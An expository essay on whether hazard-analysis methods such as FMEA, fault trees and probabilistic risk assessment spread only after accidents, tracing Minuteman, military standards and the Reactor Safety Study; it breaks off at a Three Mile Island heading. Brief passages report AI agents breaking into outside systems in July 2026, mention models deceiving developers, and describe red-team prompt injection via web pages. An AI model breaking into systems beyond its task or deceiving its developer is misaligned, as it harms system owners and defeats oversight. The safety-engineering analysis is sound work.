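# Do formal hazard-analysis methods spread in AI development only after accidents?

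## What hazard analysis is, and what the claim about accidents says

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before it causes any. Engineers look for the dangerous states a system could get into, what could cause them, and measures that would prevent them. Builders of aircraft, reactors, chemical plants and weapons have had formal methods for this for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been slower to adopt them. By June 2025 they had all published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie a model's capabilities to required safeguards. But Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that none of them described in detail a structured way to identify and analyse hazards.

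One explanation is that industries adopt such methods only after an accident forces them to. If that holds for AI, the first severe accident will come from a system that nobody has analyzed for hazards. An industry can tolerate this pattern when accidents are frequent and small, because it can learn from each one without great harm. The pattern is much worse when the first accident could be very large. If the explanation is wrong, other pressures, such as a customer's contract, a certification rule or the fear of a lawsuit, can lead an industry to adopt the methods without an accident, and anyone who wants AI developers to use them can apply those pressures now.

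### Hazards, accidents and near misses

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm when conditions around it are unfavourable. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear power plant. The number of people killed by a release of radioactive material depends on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers do not control the wind and may have no say over the city's location, but they can control whether the material gets out, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. By this definition, a failed brake is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, although every mid-air collision requires it, because nobody wants to prevent flight.

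An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss people care about, but definitions of loss vary. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, lists death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. Leveson and Thomas include anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a leak of sensitive information. The broader definition is more useful for AI, because an AI agent that copies a company's customer records injures nobody and damages nothing, but the company and its customers would still call it a loss.

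A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but did not. *Near-misses predict future incidents* (2026), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a maintenance worker who starts to unbolt a valve on a compressed-air line that was supposed to be empty. Some pressure blows out, but nobody gets hurt.

The word "incident" can mean an event that caused serious harm or one that merely could have, and a glossary from the US National Academies applies it to both. Regulators differ on which events count. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health count any escape of an organism from containment, even a spill that came nowhere near making anyone ill. In AI law, the EU AI Act uses "serious incident" mainly for harm that has occurred, while California's SB 53 also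 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and nobody has yet been harmed (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

If near misses counted as accidents, the claim that hazard-analysis methods spread only after accidents would be almost impossible to refute, because almost any industry has had near misses before it did anything about safety. A method that spreads after nothing worse than a near miss is therefore evidence that adoption can happen without an accident.

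### Testing, investigation and the safety case

Writers on AI safety often confuse hazard analysis with several similar activities. Suppose a company plans to use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on the company's computers. Before anyone switches the agent on, a team doing hazard analysis would ask which states of the whole setup would be dangerous. One such state is the agent having working passwords for systems outside its task. The team would then ask how that could happen. Someone might leave a password in a configuration file, or an administrator might grant broad access to save time. The team would also look for a remedy, such as passwords that expire when the task ends.

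A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as how many of fifty hacking exercises it solves. A high score makes the stray passwords more worrying, but it doesn't show whether the agent can reach any of them. In red-teaming, people attack the system on purpose. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in a web page to see whether the agent obeys it. Sidhu and colleagues describe both evaluations and red-teaming as tests against failure modes that somebody has anticipated, and hazard analysis is a way to anticipate them.

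*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts safety engineers, who usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models of their processes, with frontier developers, who have benchmarks. MIRI has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI and is not a neutral judge of the companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) supports the broader criticism, finding that emerging frontier safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

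An incident investigation starts from something that has already gone wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA, which looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts, as a method for use during development, and a related method, CAST, as one for use after an accident. They also report a small example of an investigation from the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to.

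A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The owner of the coding agent might argue that it is safe enough to edit code on an isolated test network, citing the hazard analysis, the evaluation scores and the monitoring logs. Without the hazard analysis, the argument would cover only the dangers the owner happened to think of.

Even a hazard analysis made before a system has caused any harm draws partly on harm caused by other systems, which blurs these boundaries in a way that matters for the claim. The Department of Defense tells programmes to find hazards by systematically analysing hardware, software, interfaces and intended use, and also to use mishap data and lessons from similar older systems. Engineers working on a new technology have less of this material, so their first analyses will probably be poorer.

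### What counts as spread

A method can spread in four senses. Someone first has to invent it. Some firms then choose to use it, a customer or regulator may require it, and engineers may learn to use it well enough that it changes what they build. An accident may explain one of these without explaining the others.

The invention of a hazard-analysis method is usually easy to date, but its voluntary use is harder to establish. Leveson and Thomas thank people at Ford, General Motors, Boeing and the US Air Force for comments on drafts of their handbook. This shows that the method had interested readers in those organizations by 2018, but not how many vehicles or aircraft were designed differently because of it.

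Requirements are easier to trace, but contractors under the same standard can have to do very different amounts of work. MIL-STD-882E binds a contractor only when the Department of Defense writes it into a solicitation or contract. The standard lists many specific tasks that a contract can require, including a preliminary hazard list, a system hazard analysis and a functional hazard analysis. If the contract names none of them, the contractor has to meet only the definitions and general requirements.

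Whether the analysis changes designs is the hardest thing to establish and the most important. The Department of Defense's ranking of remedies by effectiveness offers a rough test. The best remedy is a design choice that removes the hazard. Next come design changes that make the mishap rarer or milder, then added safety devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The department tells programmes to avoid relying on the last group alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. If a firm analyses a deadly hazard and adds only a sign and a training course, the analysis has not changed the design.

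### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that no industry puts a hazard-analysis method into broad use without a prior accident. "Broad use" should mean that most firms in the industry use the method, or that a customer or regulator requires it. A method that exists only on paper, or that only a few firms have adopted voluntarily, would not count.

The strong form of the claim is false if even one industry clearly brought a formal hazard-analysis method into broad use before it had suffered a severe accident of the kind the method addresses. Without both limits on what counts as an accident, the claim could never be refuted, because a defender could always cite some earlier accident, however small or unrelated. Boilers, for example, exploded long before anyone built a reactor. The Department of Defense's "catastrophic" category is a workable standard for severity.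 It covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. An industry that adopted a method after learning from another industry's accident also counts against the strong form, since the worry about AI is that developers will wait for an accident of their own.

The weak form of the claim is that accidents speed up and widen the use of methods that engineers already have. Because this is a claim about rates, one counterexample cannot refute it, but a pattern could. It would be less plausible if use of the methods grew as fast before severe accidents as after them, or as fast in industries that had none. It would also be less plausible if authorities usually responded to accidents with prosecutions and new equipment, without changing the analytical methods. An inquiry that recommended a method by name, followed by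 a rule requiring it, would support the weak form.

The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false, and the practical advice depends on which holds. If the strong form is true, people can do little before an accident except prepare for it. If only the weak form is true, contracts and regulation can bring the methods in early, and preparation also affects what people turn to if an accident does happen. Both forms can now be tested in AI, because in July 2026 developers' own agents broke into outside systems. What the developers were doing before that month is evidence about the strong form, and what they changed afterwards is evidence about the weak form.

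### Focusing events

Political scientists have studied a claim similar to the weak form. They call a sudden, rare and harmful event that pushes a problem up governments' agendas a "focusing event". The idea goes back to John Kingdon's 1984 work, which Signé (2026) reviews in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. In the first, people come to recognise problems, and in the second, specialists work out solutions, often with no particular crisis in mind. The third is politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. Change becomes possible when the three meet during a short "policy window", and an accident is one thing that can open it.

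Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that specialists may have to produce solutions before policymakers turn to a problem, because attention often shifts before anyone can work through the options from scratch. Existing solutions therefore have an advantage when policymakers do pay attention. Engineers developed some hazard-analysis methods early. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which traces the failure of each part to its effects, and fault-tree analysis, which works back from one unwanted event to its causes, both came out of weapons programmes. On this theory, an accident would be much more likely to turn an existing method into a rule than to produce a new method.

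Accidents do not do this reliably. Cairney and Zahariadis note that many policy windows open but most close before anyone uses them. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. According to Signé's summary of that work, what happens next depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to press the issue. The weak form of the claim should therefore hold best where investigators can say plainly what went wrong and a professional body already has a method to recommend.

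The theory is also limited because Kingdon and his successors set out to explain governments. Signé distinguishes getting an issue onto the agenda from formal adoption, and adoption from what happens in practice. Much hazard analysis spreads through purchasing departments and chief engineers, who can change a contract without waiting for a policy window. Focusing events can help explain why a regulator comes to require a method, but they explain less about why a firm adopts one unprompted or whether its engineers use it well.

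### Two traps in the historical evidence

A safety rule's appearance a few years after an accident is weak evidence that the accident caused it, because in an industry with regular accidents almost any rule will follow one. Suppose severe accidents happen at random, on average once every five years. A regulator who picked the date of a new rule at random would still have about an 86 per cent chance (1 − e⁻²) of issuing it within ten years after an accident. The drafting history is better evidence, because it can show whether work on the rule began before the accident and whether the inquiry asked for that method in particular. It also helps to know whether similar industries without an accident made the same change at about the same time.

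The surviving record also covers adoption after accidents better than adoption for other reasons. After a disaster, an official inquiry takes testimony and publishes its findings. When a firm adopts a method because a customer asked for it, the record is a contract clause and some binders that few outsiders read. A firm whose analysis prevented an accident leaves even less evidence, because no inquiry follows. Research can have the same bias. Birkland's *After Disaster* studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A study that starts from disasters can show how often they lead to change, but it cannot count the changes that happened without one.

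AI has a similar problem. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely use such records to detect trouble. Mylius could judge only what the companies had chosen to describe. If a developer did a careful hazard analysis in 2024 but kept it confidential, outsiders could not distinguish it from a developer that had done none.

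## 1949 to 1969: FMEA and fault trees come out of weapons programmes

FMEA and fault-tree analysis both came out of American weapons programmes. The early records of FMEA are patchy, and it is hard to say what prompted anyone to write the method down. Fault-tree analysis is much better documented. A committee that reviewed the Minuteman missile in 1961 recorded its fears, and a Boeing plan from 1963 sets out what the Air Force then required by contract.

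### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA starts from the parts of a system. In a simple example, a pump fills a pressure tank. When the pressure reaches a set limit, a switch opens and a relay cuts the pump's power. If the pump keeps running, a relief valve lets the excess out. An engineer doing an FMEA of this system lists every part and the ways it could fail, which are called failure modes. For each mode, the engineer works out the effect on neighbouring parts and then on the whole system, and rates how severe the effect on the system would be. Finally, the engineer asks how anyone would detect the failure and decides what to do about it.

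| Part | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Severity | Detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure switch | Sticks closed | Relay stays on | Pump runs on; relief valve vents | Marginal | Valve vents audibly | Add a second switch |
| Relay | Contacts weld together | Pump keeps its power after the switch opens | Pump runs on; relief valve vents | Marginal | Valve vents audibly | Fit a heavier relay |
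| Relief valve | Sticks shut | Excess pressure cannot escape | None while the pump stops on time | None by itself | Only a test reveals it | Test monthly |

Each row of the table traces the effects of one failure, assuming everything else works. The tank bursts only when the pump fails to stop and the valve also sticks, so no row covers it. A careful engineer will notice that pair in a system this small, but a system with a thousand parts has almost half a million pairs.

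The military version adds a second stage, criticality analysis, which ranks the failures. Engineers call the combined procedure FMECA. Its best-known form is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Engineers following it document every probable failure, determine its effect on the system, rank it by severity and identify single failure points, the parts whose failure alone would defeat the system. *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967), from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, advises starting the analysis early in the design and updating it as the design changes.

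Most accounts trace FMEA to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure dated 9 November 1949. In *History of FMEA*, a thread on a forum for quality engineers, Jimmy123 asked who had seen the document, and nobody who replied could produce a copy. The cover of the 1980 military standard for FMEA lists the two documents it replaced, which date from 1974 and 1977. *FMECA for C4ISR Facilities*, a manual for military command and communications sites, credits the method to NASA, which was not founded until 1958.

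The 1949 date may well be right, since the later standards carry the same number, 1629. But without the procedure's text it is impossible to tell whether an accident prompted it, so the origin of FMEA is not evidence for or against the claim. Judging by the later documents, reliability mattered at least as much as safety. The Reliability Analysis Center, which published a guide to the military procedure, describes the technique as classifying failures by their effect on mission success as well as on people and equipment.

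### The risk priority number

Later users of FMEA, including car makers, added a score called the risk priority number. A team rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A detection rating of 10 means the failure will almost certainly go unnoticed. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the score, then works through the failure modes from the highest score down.

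Multiplying the ratings can rank a potentially deadly failure below a minor one. A failure that could kill someone might rate 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, for a score of 100. A failure that only annoys the customer might rate 4, 5 and 5, which also gives 100. If the team then finds a slightly better way to detect the deadly failure and lowers its detection rating from 5 to 4, its score falls to 80 and it ranks below the minor failure.

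This happens because the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a 9, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad as a 4. Multiplication treats the ranks as measured quantities, so a failure that could kill someone can get a low score if its other ratings are good. Ties are also common, because the thousand possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores. A team can avoid the worst of these problems by sorting on severity first, as the military procedure does, and using the other ratings to set priorities within each severity level.

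### Fault trees

Fault-tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, called the top event, and traces its causes step by step to failures of individual parts. IEEE's introduction, *Fault Tree Analysis*, describes the two main connections in the diagram. Under an OR gate any one of the causes is enough, and under an AND gate all of them must be present together.

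Choosing the top event takes judgement. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for designers and managers, gives the example of a lawnmower manufacturer. The obvious choice is injury to the operator, but the manufacturer may worry more about lawsuits from a bystander hit by a flying blade, and the most useful top event may be the loss of the nut that holds the blade on. Each tree has only one top event, so a danger that nobody chooses as a top event appears in a tree only if it could lead to one that somebody did choose.

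Boeing's guide has a third gate, INHIBIT, for causes that matter only under some condition. For example, a steering fault may pull an aircraft sideways during take-off, but the aircraft leaves the runway only if the pull is too strong for the controls to correct.

For the tank, the top event is a burst. Two things must happen together, so an AND gate sits at the top: the pump fails to stop, and the relief valve sticks. The pump fails to stop if the switch sticks or the relay welds, so those two sit under an OR gate. Suppose that on any one filling the chance of a stuck switch is 0.001, of a welded relay 0.0005 and of a stuck valve 0.01. If the failures are independent, the chance of a burst is

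(0.001 + 0.0005) × 0.01 = 0.000015,

or about one filling in 67,000. (Adding the first two chances double-counts the rare case in which both happen, but the error is negligible here.)

The tree also gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. The tank has two. A stuck switch with a stuck valve contributes 0.00001 to the total, and a welded relay with a stuck valve contributes the other 0.000005. Each requires two failures, so no single failure can burst the tank. An engineer who could afford only one improvement would improve the valve, because it appears in both sets.

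### When one cause defeats both safeguards

Now suppose that damp air can corrode the equipment badly enough to disable both the pump's cut-off and the relief valve, and that the chance of this on any one filling is 0.0001. Corrosion is a tenth as likely as a stuck switch and a hundredth as likely as a stuck valve. But it needs no partner, so it forms a cut set of its own, and the chance of a burst becomes

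0.000015 + 0.0001 = 0.000115.

The risk is now nearly eight times as high, and corrosion accounts for about 87 per cent of it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards the analyst had assumed were independent. It changes which repairs are worth making. A valve ten times as reliable would have cut the original risk by 90 per cent, but would now cut the total by only about 12 per cent.

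An analyst can include the corrosion in the tree and still get the wrong answer. Corrosion disables both safeguards, so it belongs under both branches, giving the pump branch a probability of 0.0016 and the valve branch 0.0101. Multiplying these at the AND gate gives about 0.000016, a seventh of the true figure, because the multiplication treats one patch of corrosion as two independent events that must both occur.

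Engineers working on Minuteman understood this problem almost from the start. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in 1963 for a later version of the missile system, warns that a fault shared by two branches under an AND gate always makes the calculated risk too low. Simplifying the logic before putting in any numbers corrects this. Suppose A is corrosion, B is a pump failure from other causes and C is a valve failure from other causes, with addition standing for OR and multiplication for AND. Then (A + B)(A + C) reduces to A + BC, which correctly shows that corrosion is sufficient by itself. Boeing added that an analyst must not drop a shared fault merely because it looks negligible beside the others at its own gate, as corrosion can.

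For trees too large to simplify, the plan also offered a rougher method, which was to treat the shared fault as certain everywhere except in one place. This gives 0.0016 for the valve branch of the tank, which is about fourteen times too high but errs on the safe side. Neither method helps if nobody has thought of the damp air. Boeing told its contractors to assume that failures occur at random and to start from a system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated", so they could easily miss a shared weakness in the design.

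Time matters as well, because a hidden fault can wait for a second one. Boeing gave each failure a rate, λ, and a duration, τ, which ends when somebody repairs the fault or it stops mattering. Two failures under an AND gate then coincide at a rate of roughly

λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂),

because either one can arrive while the other is still present. Boeing's plan assumed that a fault which normal maintenance detects and repairs would last 48 hours. Suppose each of two parts fails once in a million hours. If maintenance catches both, the durations add up to 96 hours. If one fault goes unnoticed for a year, they add up to about 8,800 hours, and the two failures coincide about 92 times as often, although neither part has become any less reliable.

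### Fear of an accidental launch

A Minuteman squadron had fifty missiles in unmanned silos. About a thousand wires ran from each launch control centre into a network that carried firing commands, status reports and maintenance checks. In July 1961, with the first missile due to be ready within a year, the Secretary of the Air Force set up a committee to examine the system's safety and its flexibility in choosing targets. James Fletcher of Space General Corporation chaired it, and the members included physicists, defence officials and engineers from Bell Telephone Laboratories.

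The committee's findings survive in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961). The committee noted that safety devices aboard ships reflect past naval accidents, but argued that missile safety could not develop this way because the risks were "too great to wait for experience to show up deficiencies". It was concerned about an accidental or unauthorised launch, which had never happened.

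The committee also thought the existing rules were out of date. A Defense Department directive of June 1960 required safety studies of nuclear weapons, but it dealt mainly with people and how they handled warheads. In Minuteman, machines had taken over much of the work, and the committee knew of no precedent for safety rules for such an automated system.

The specifications for Minuteman gave a tiny probability of accidental launch. The committee replied that there was a much greater chance that the analysts had missed the worst way the system could fail, so figures that small meant very little. It also distrusted calculations that treated events as independent, especially human actions, and pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tended to come in spurts. The same doubt applies to any safeguard that depends on two people. If both work under the same strain, the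 chance that both will act wrongly may be far higher than the chance for one multiplied by itself.

As a remedy, the committee first considered stationing officers beside every silo to hold a switch that physically disabled the missile. The Air Force's missile developers estimated that this would double the operating cost over five years. The committee settled for a remote version that would keep each missile disabled until it received an enabling order separate from the launch command. Boeing's sample fault trees of 1963 include faults in a "launch enable" signal and a safety control switch, so the design had probably changed by then. If so, the change came from engineering judgement, before fault trees became a contract requirement.

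The developers had reasons to resist changes. A major change could take two years to test and approve, and new groups of missiles were due to enter service every three months. The committee thought the Air Force could have made all the safety improvements two or three years earlier, when the design was new. It recommended more studies of how the system could fail, and noted that the Air Force had already set up a group at the Western Electric Company to do them.

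Western Electric co-owned Bell Laboratories, so the study that introduced fault trees probably grew out of this work. H. A. Watson of Bell devised the method with A. Mearns to evaluate the Minuteman launch control system. Ericson (1999) dates this to about 1961 in slides on the method's history, while Boeing and IEEE give 1962. The dates are compatible, because Bell's *Launch Control Safety Study* is dated 15 September 1962 and the work must have begun earlier.

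### From one contract to other industries

The Air Force then required fault trees in its letter contract, to determine the probabilities of an inadvertent launch and of a faulty launch, in which the equipment malfunctions or the missile gets improper flight instructions. Boeing planned the work for seven companies, including itself. Each would analyse its own equipment, and Boeing would combine the results into trees for the whole weapon system. The companies were to meet every month and deliver an updated analysis every quarter. They also had to supply failure-mode analyses as supporting data, so the two methods were already used together, with the study of individual parts supplying the faults at the bottom of the tree.

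The plan required Boeing to put a number on the risk, identify failures that contributed too much to it, and recommend corrections. Boeing also had to examine not just the missile on alert but tests, calibration, maintenance equipment and any unsafe condition that the crews' test gear might leave behind.

The method next spread through people who had worked with it. According to Ericson, David Haasl of Boeing took it up in 1963, and engineers presented the first papers on it at a safety symposium in Seattle in June 1965. By about 1966 Boeing was using fault trees on commercial aircraft. Boeing also lists a planned supersonic airliner and an air-launched missile among the projects that used them. Haasl later helped teach a course on fault trees to more than 200 staff and contractors of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, where they became part of probabilistic risk assessment. The move from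 missiles to airliners therefore began inside a single company, and its engineers did not need an accident to see that the technique was useful.

Whether the trees made Minuteman safer is harder to establish. Boeing wrote that they had helped designers remove or control many hazards "before accidents occurred", and that the Air Force rated Minuteman the safest of its intercontinental missiles. But Boeing was promoting its own work, and the comparison is not a fair test of the method because Minuteman burned solid fuel, while the early Atlas and Titan missiles used liquid propellants that were dangerous to store and load. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) attributes the absence of a catastrophe to conservative engineering that kept unnecessarily complex software out of critical functions. Leveson is an engineer at MIT and co-author of the STPA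 handbook. Fault trees and conservative engineering could both have helped, and the lack of an accidental launch does not show which did.

### The silo explosions and MIL-STD-882

*An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) gives a rival history in which accidents came first. It describes missile programmes of the 1950s in which each designer was responsible for the reliability of one component but nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole, and problems at the boundaries between components went unnoticed. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during testing. The Air Force was used to blaming pilots for most accidents, but it could not do so with unpiloted missiles. Investigators traced many of the early losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management, and according to Leveson, the discipline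 of system safety developed as a result.

The dates make it hard to accept the four explosions as an explanation of fault trees. Atlas F squadrons became operational from the autumn of 1962, and the explosions are usually dated from June 1963 to May 1964. The Minuteman committee reported in September 1961 and Bell in September 1962, before any of the explosions.

Titan is harder to classify. One Titan I exploded in a test silo in California in December 1960 and another in an operational silo there in May 1962, so the Air Force already had reason to worry about missiles in silos. But these accidents involved propellants and ground equipment, while the fault trees in the Minuteman contract had unintended launches as their top events. The committee also asked for an analysis of a fire in the silo, but its main recommendations dealt with launch commands, codes and access to the equipment.

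In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion. This was an accident for the bomber and its crew, but it was only a near miss for an unintended nuclear explosion, so under the definitions used here it does not support the strong form of the claim.

The Minuteman contract is therefore a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, because a customer required seven companies to use a formal method before the accident it addressed had happened. The counterexample is narrow because it covers one missile programme rather than a whole industry, and the customer had unusual power over its suppliers and was facing a possible nuclear war.

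The broader requirements have a more mixed history. The Air Force's missile division issued a general specification for system safety in 1962, and the Air Force issued a wider one, MIL-S-38130, in 1963. In July 1969 the Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, which extended the approach across the armed services and from which the present standard derives. The first specification came after the first Titan loss but before the Atlas F explosions. By 1969 the accident record was much worse, including a fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, that killed 53 workers in August 1965.

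*Missile Safety* (Porch, 1962), a short RAND Corporation paper, shows both motives at work before the Atlas F explosions. The Air Force had first run missile safety as part of its flight safety programme, but found this inadequate once large missiles became operational. A pilot can often land a faulty aircraft for repair, while the failure of one small component may destroy a missile. The Air Force had therefore brought its safety work under one office, with a directorate for missiles. Enough accidents had already happened for Porch to report that most began in the ground equipment, but the aim was to prevent failures "before they occur even once".

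In one of Porch's examples, the Air Force had paved some launch sites with asphalt. Liquid oxygen spilled on asphalt forms an explosive gel so sensitive that the scuff of a shoe can set it off. The Air Force recognised the danger early enough that it had to repave very few areas with concrete. Porch prepared the paper with help from the Air Force's safety office, which helps explain its flattering tone, but the account does show that preventive work was under way by the end of 1962.

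The accidents probably helped turn a missile programme's practice into a rule for the whole department. Leveson's account helps explain why the rule covered entire systems, since the early losses had exposed problems that no designer of a single component was responsible for. The timing is weaker evidence, because missiles exploded so often that a rule introduced at almost any point would have followed an accident. Leveson also gives a reason that has little to do with particular losses. Missile and space programmes kept introducing untried technology and had few chances to learn from long experience, so their engineers had to rely more on analysis.

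The evidence from the nuclear weapons laboratories is ambiguous in the same way. Sandia engineered the non-nuclear parts of the bombs, and Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates the arrival of fault-tree methods there to between late 1964 and mid-1966. Two accidents involving nuclear weapons had occurred in 1964, which fits the weak form of the claim. But Sandia had formed its first system safety organisation in 1960, and by 1964 fault trees were a contract requirement on Minuteman, so Sandia's engineers had another good reason to learn the method.

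## 1957 to 1995: accidents turn available methods into requirements in nuclear power, spaceflight, chemicals and offshore oil

The Air Force could require fault trees in the Minuteman contract because it was paying for the missile. Power stations, chemical works and oil platforms had no single customer with that much influence, so formal analysis became compulsory only when a regulator demanded it. NASA set its own rules. In all four industries, engineers had a usable method before the best-known accident, but most firms did not use it or did not act on what it found.

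### Reactor safety without probabilities

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated and promoted American nuclear power until 1975. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the AEC's successor, the NRC, the AEC at first required designers to consider a set of "design-basis accidents", such as a loss of outside power or the rupture of a large pipe, and to fit the equipment a plant needed to survive them. Engineers chose these accidents by judging what was credible. A meteor strike was possible, but nobody thought it credible enough to design for.

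The AEC required this structured look at what could go wrong before any commercial plant had suffered a severe accident. That counts only slightly against the strong form of the claim, because designers mostly worked through events that experts had already thought of and did not have to search for others. No one could say how likely a disaster was, either.

The AEC's advisers first made up for this ignorance with distance. In the late 1940s a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed that the empty zone around a reactor should have a radius, in miles, of

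0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

Under the rule, a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts would need an exclusion zone reaching five miles in every direction. The rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, the remote site in Washington State where the government made plutonium. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric, which ran Hanford, suggested treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining the probabilities. General Electric gave up on realistic estimates after eight months because its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure and none of them knew both reactors and statistics.

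The AEC published its first major study of a civilian reactor accident, WASH-740, in March 1957. WASH-740 estimated that the worst case would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The study had no method for calculating the likelihood of such an accident, and some of the experts consulted refused to give a number. When the AEC updated the study in 1965, reactors had grown and the consequences looked worse. It hired a contractor to put the consequences in context by estimating their probability, and the contractor's estimate was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ catastrophic accidents a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a catastrophic accident. AEC staff recognised that the contractor had not dealt properly with common-cause failures. The AEC decided not to publish the update.

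In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study. Protests against new plants were growing, and critics doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. Hendrie (1979), writing to Congress as chairman of the NRC, gave another reason for the study. In August 1972 the AEC had told Congress that the study would inform recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents.

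Reactor accidents had already happened by then. An accident at a small Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators in January 1961, and some fuel melted at the Fermi 1 plant near Detroit in October 1966. But Bartel doesn't attribute the decision to start the study to either accident. The American Nuclear Society article *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* likewise traces the study to decades of technical and political trouble. The first full risk assessment of a nuclear plant seems to have come from political pressure and an argument about liability.

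### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

MIT professor Norman Rasmussen led the new study with Saul Levine of the AEC. More than 50 contractors and staff worked on it for over three years. The final version, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard in turn, depending on whether it works. Each path through the tree is one possible accident. A fault tree for each safeguard gives the chance that it will fail.

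Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and when it does, the containment building fails one time in ten. The core then melts inside an intact building at a rate of

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.000009 a year,

or about once in 110,000 years. It melts and releases radioactive material outside at a rate of

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year,

or once in a million years.

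The order of the questions matters because an early failure can make later ones more likely. If cooling and containment depend on the same electricity supply, and that supply fails after one pipe break in 1,000, those failures alone add one release every million years, which doubles the risk.

For each path, the team estimated how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would take it and how many people it would harm. The team then added up the paths' frequencies to get the frequency of accidents of each size. The whole procedure is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

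The team concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, more often than most people in the industry had expected, but that most such accidents would do less harm than critics feared. It also found that small leaks, human error and a complete loss of electric power mattered more than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

The weakest part was the way officials presented the results. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. A 1975 NRC press release put the annual chance that a reactor accident would fatally injure someone living near a plant at one in five billion. Rasmussen's team could not calculate accident odds as exactly as poker odds, because it had studied only two plants and often had little data on how their equipment failed.

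### The Lewis review

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC asked seven experts to review it under Harold Lewis, a physicist. They included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, and an engineer from the electricity industry's research institute.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the combination of fault trees and event trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more. But they could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, and they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The study team had little failure data, made statistical mistakes and could not quantify common-cause failures, and even the reviewers had trouble following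 its calculations.

The group added that no set of trees can be complete, so an analyst can only try to show that whatever is missing contributes little. Von Hippel was more doubtful, questioning in a footnote whether the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience so far.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticism. Hendrie told Congress that it had withdrawn its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The *Washington Post* reported that the NRC now called the study unreliable, and the *New York Times* that it had revoked its support, but the decision was narrower than that. The NRC also supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking". Staff could use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, and had until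 30 June to write procedures for using it properly. The NRC had therefore committed itself to wider use of PRA ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Three Mile Island

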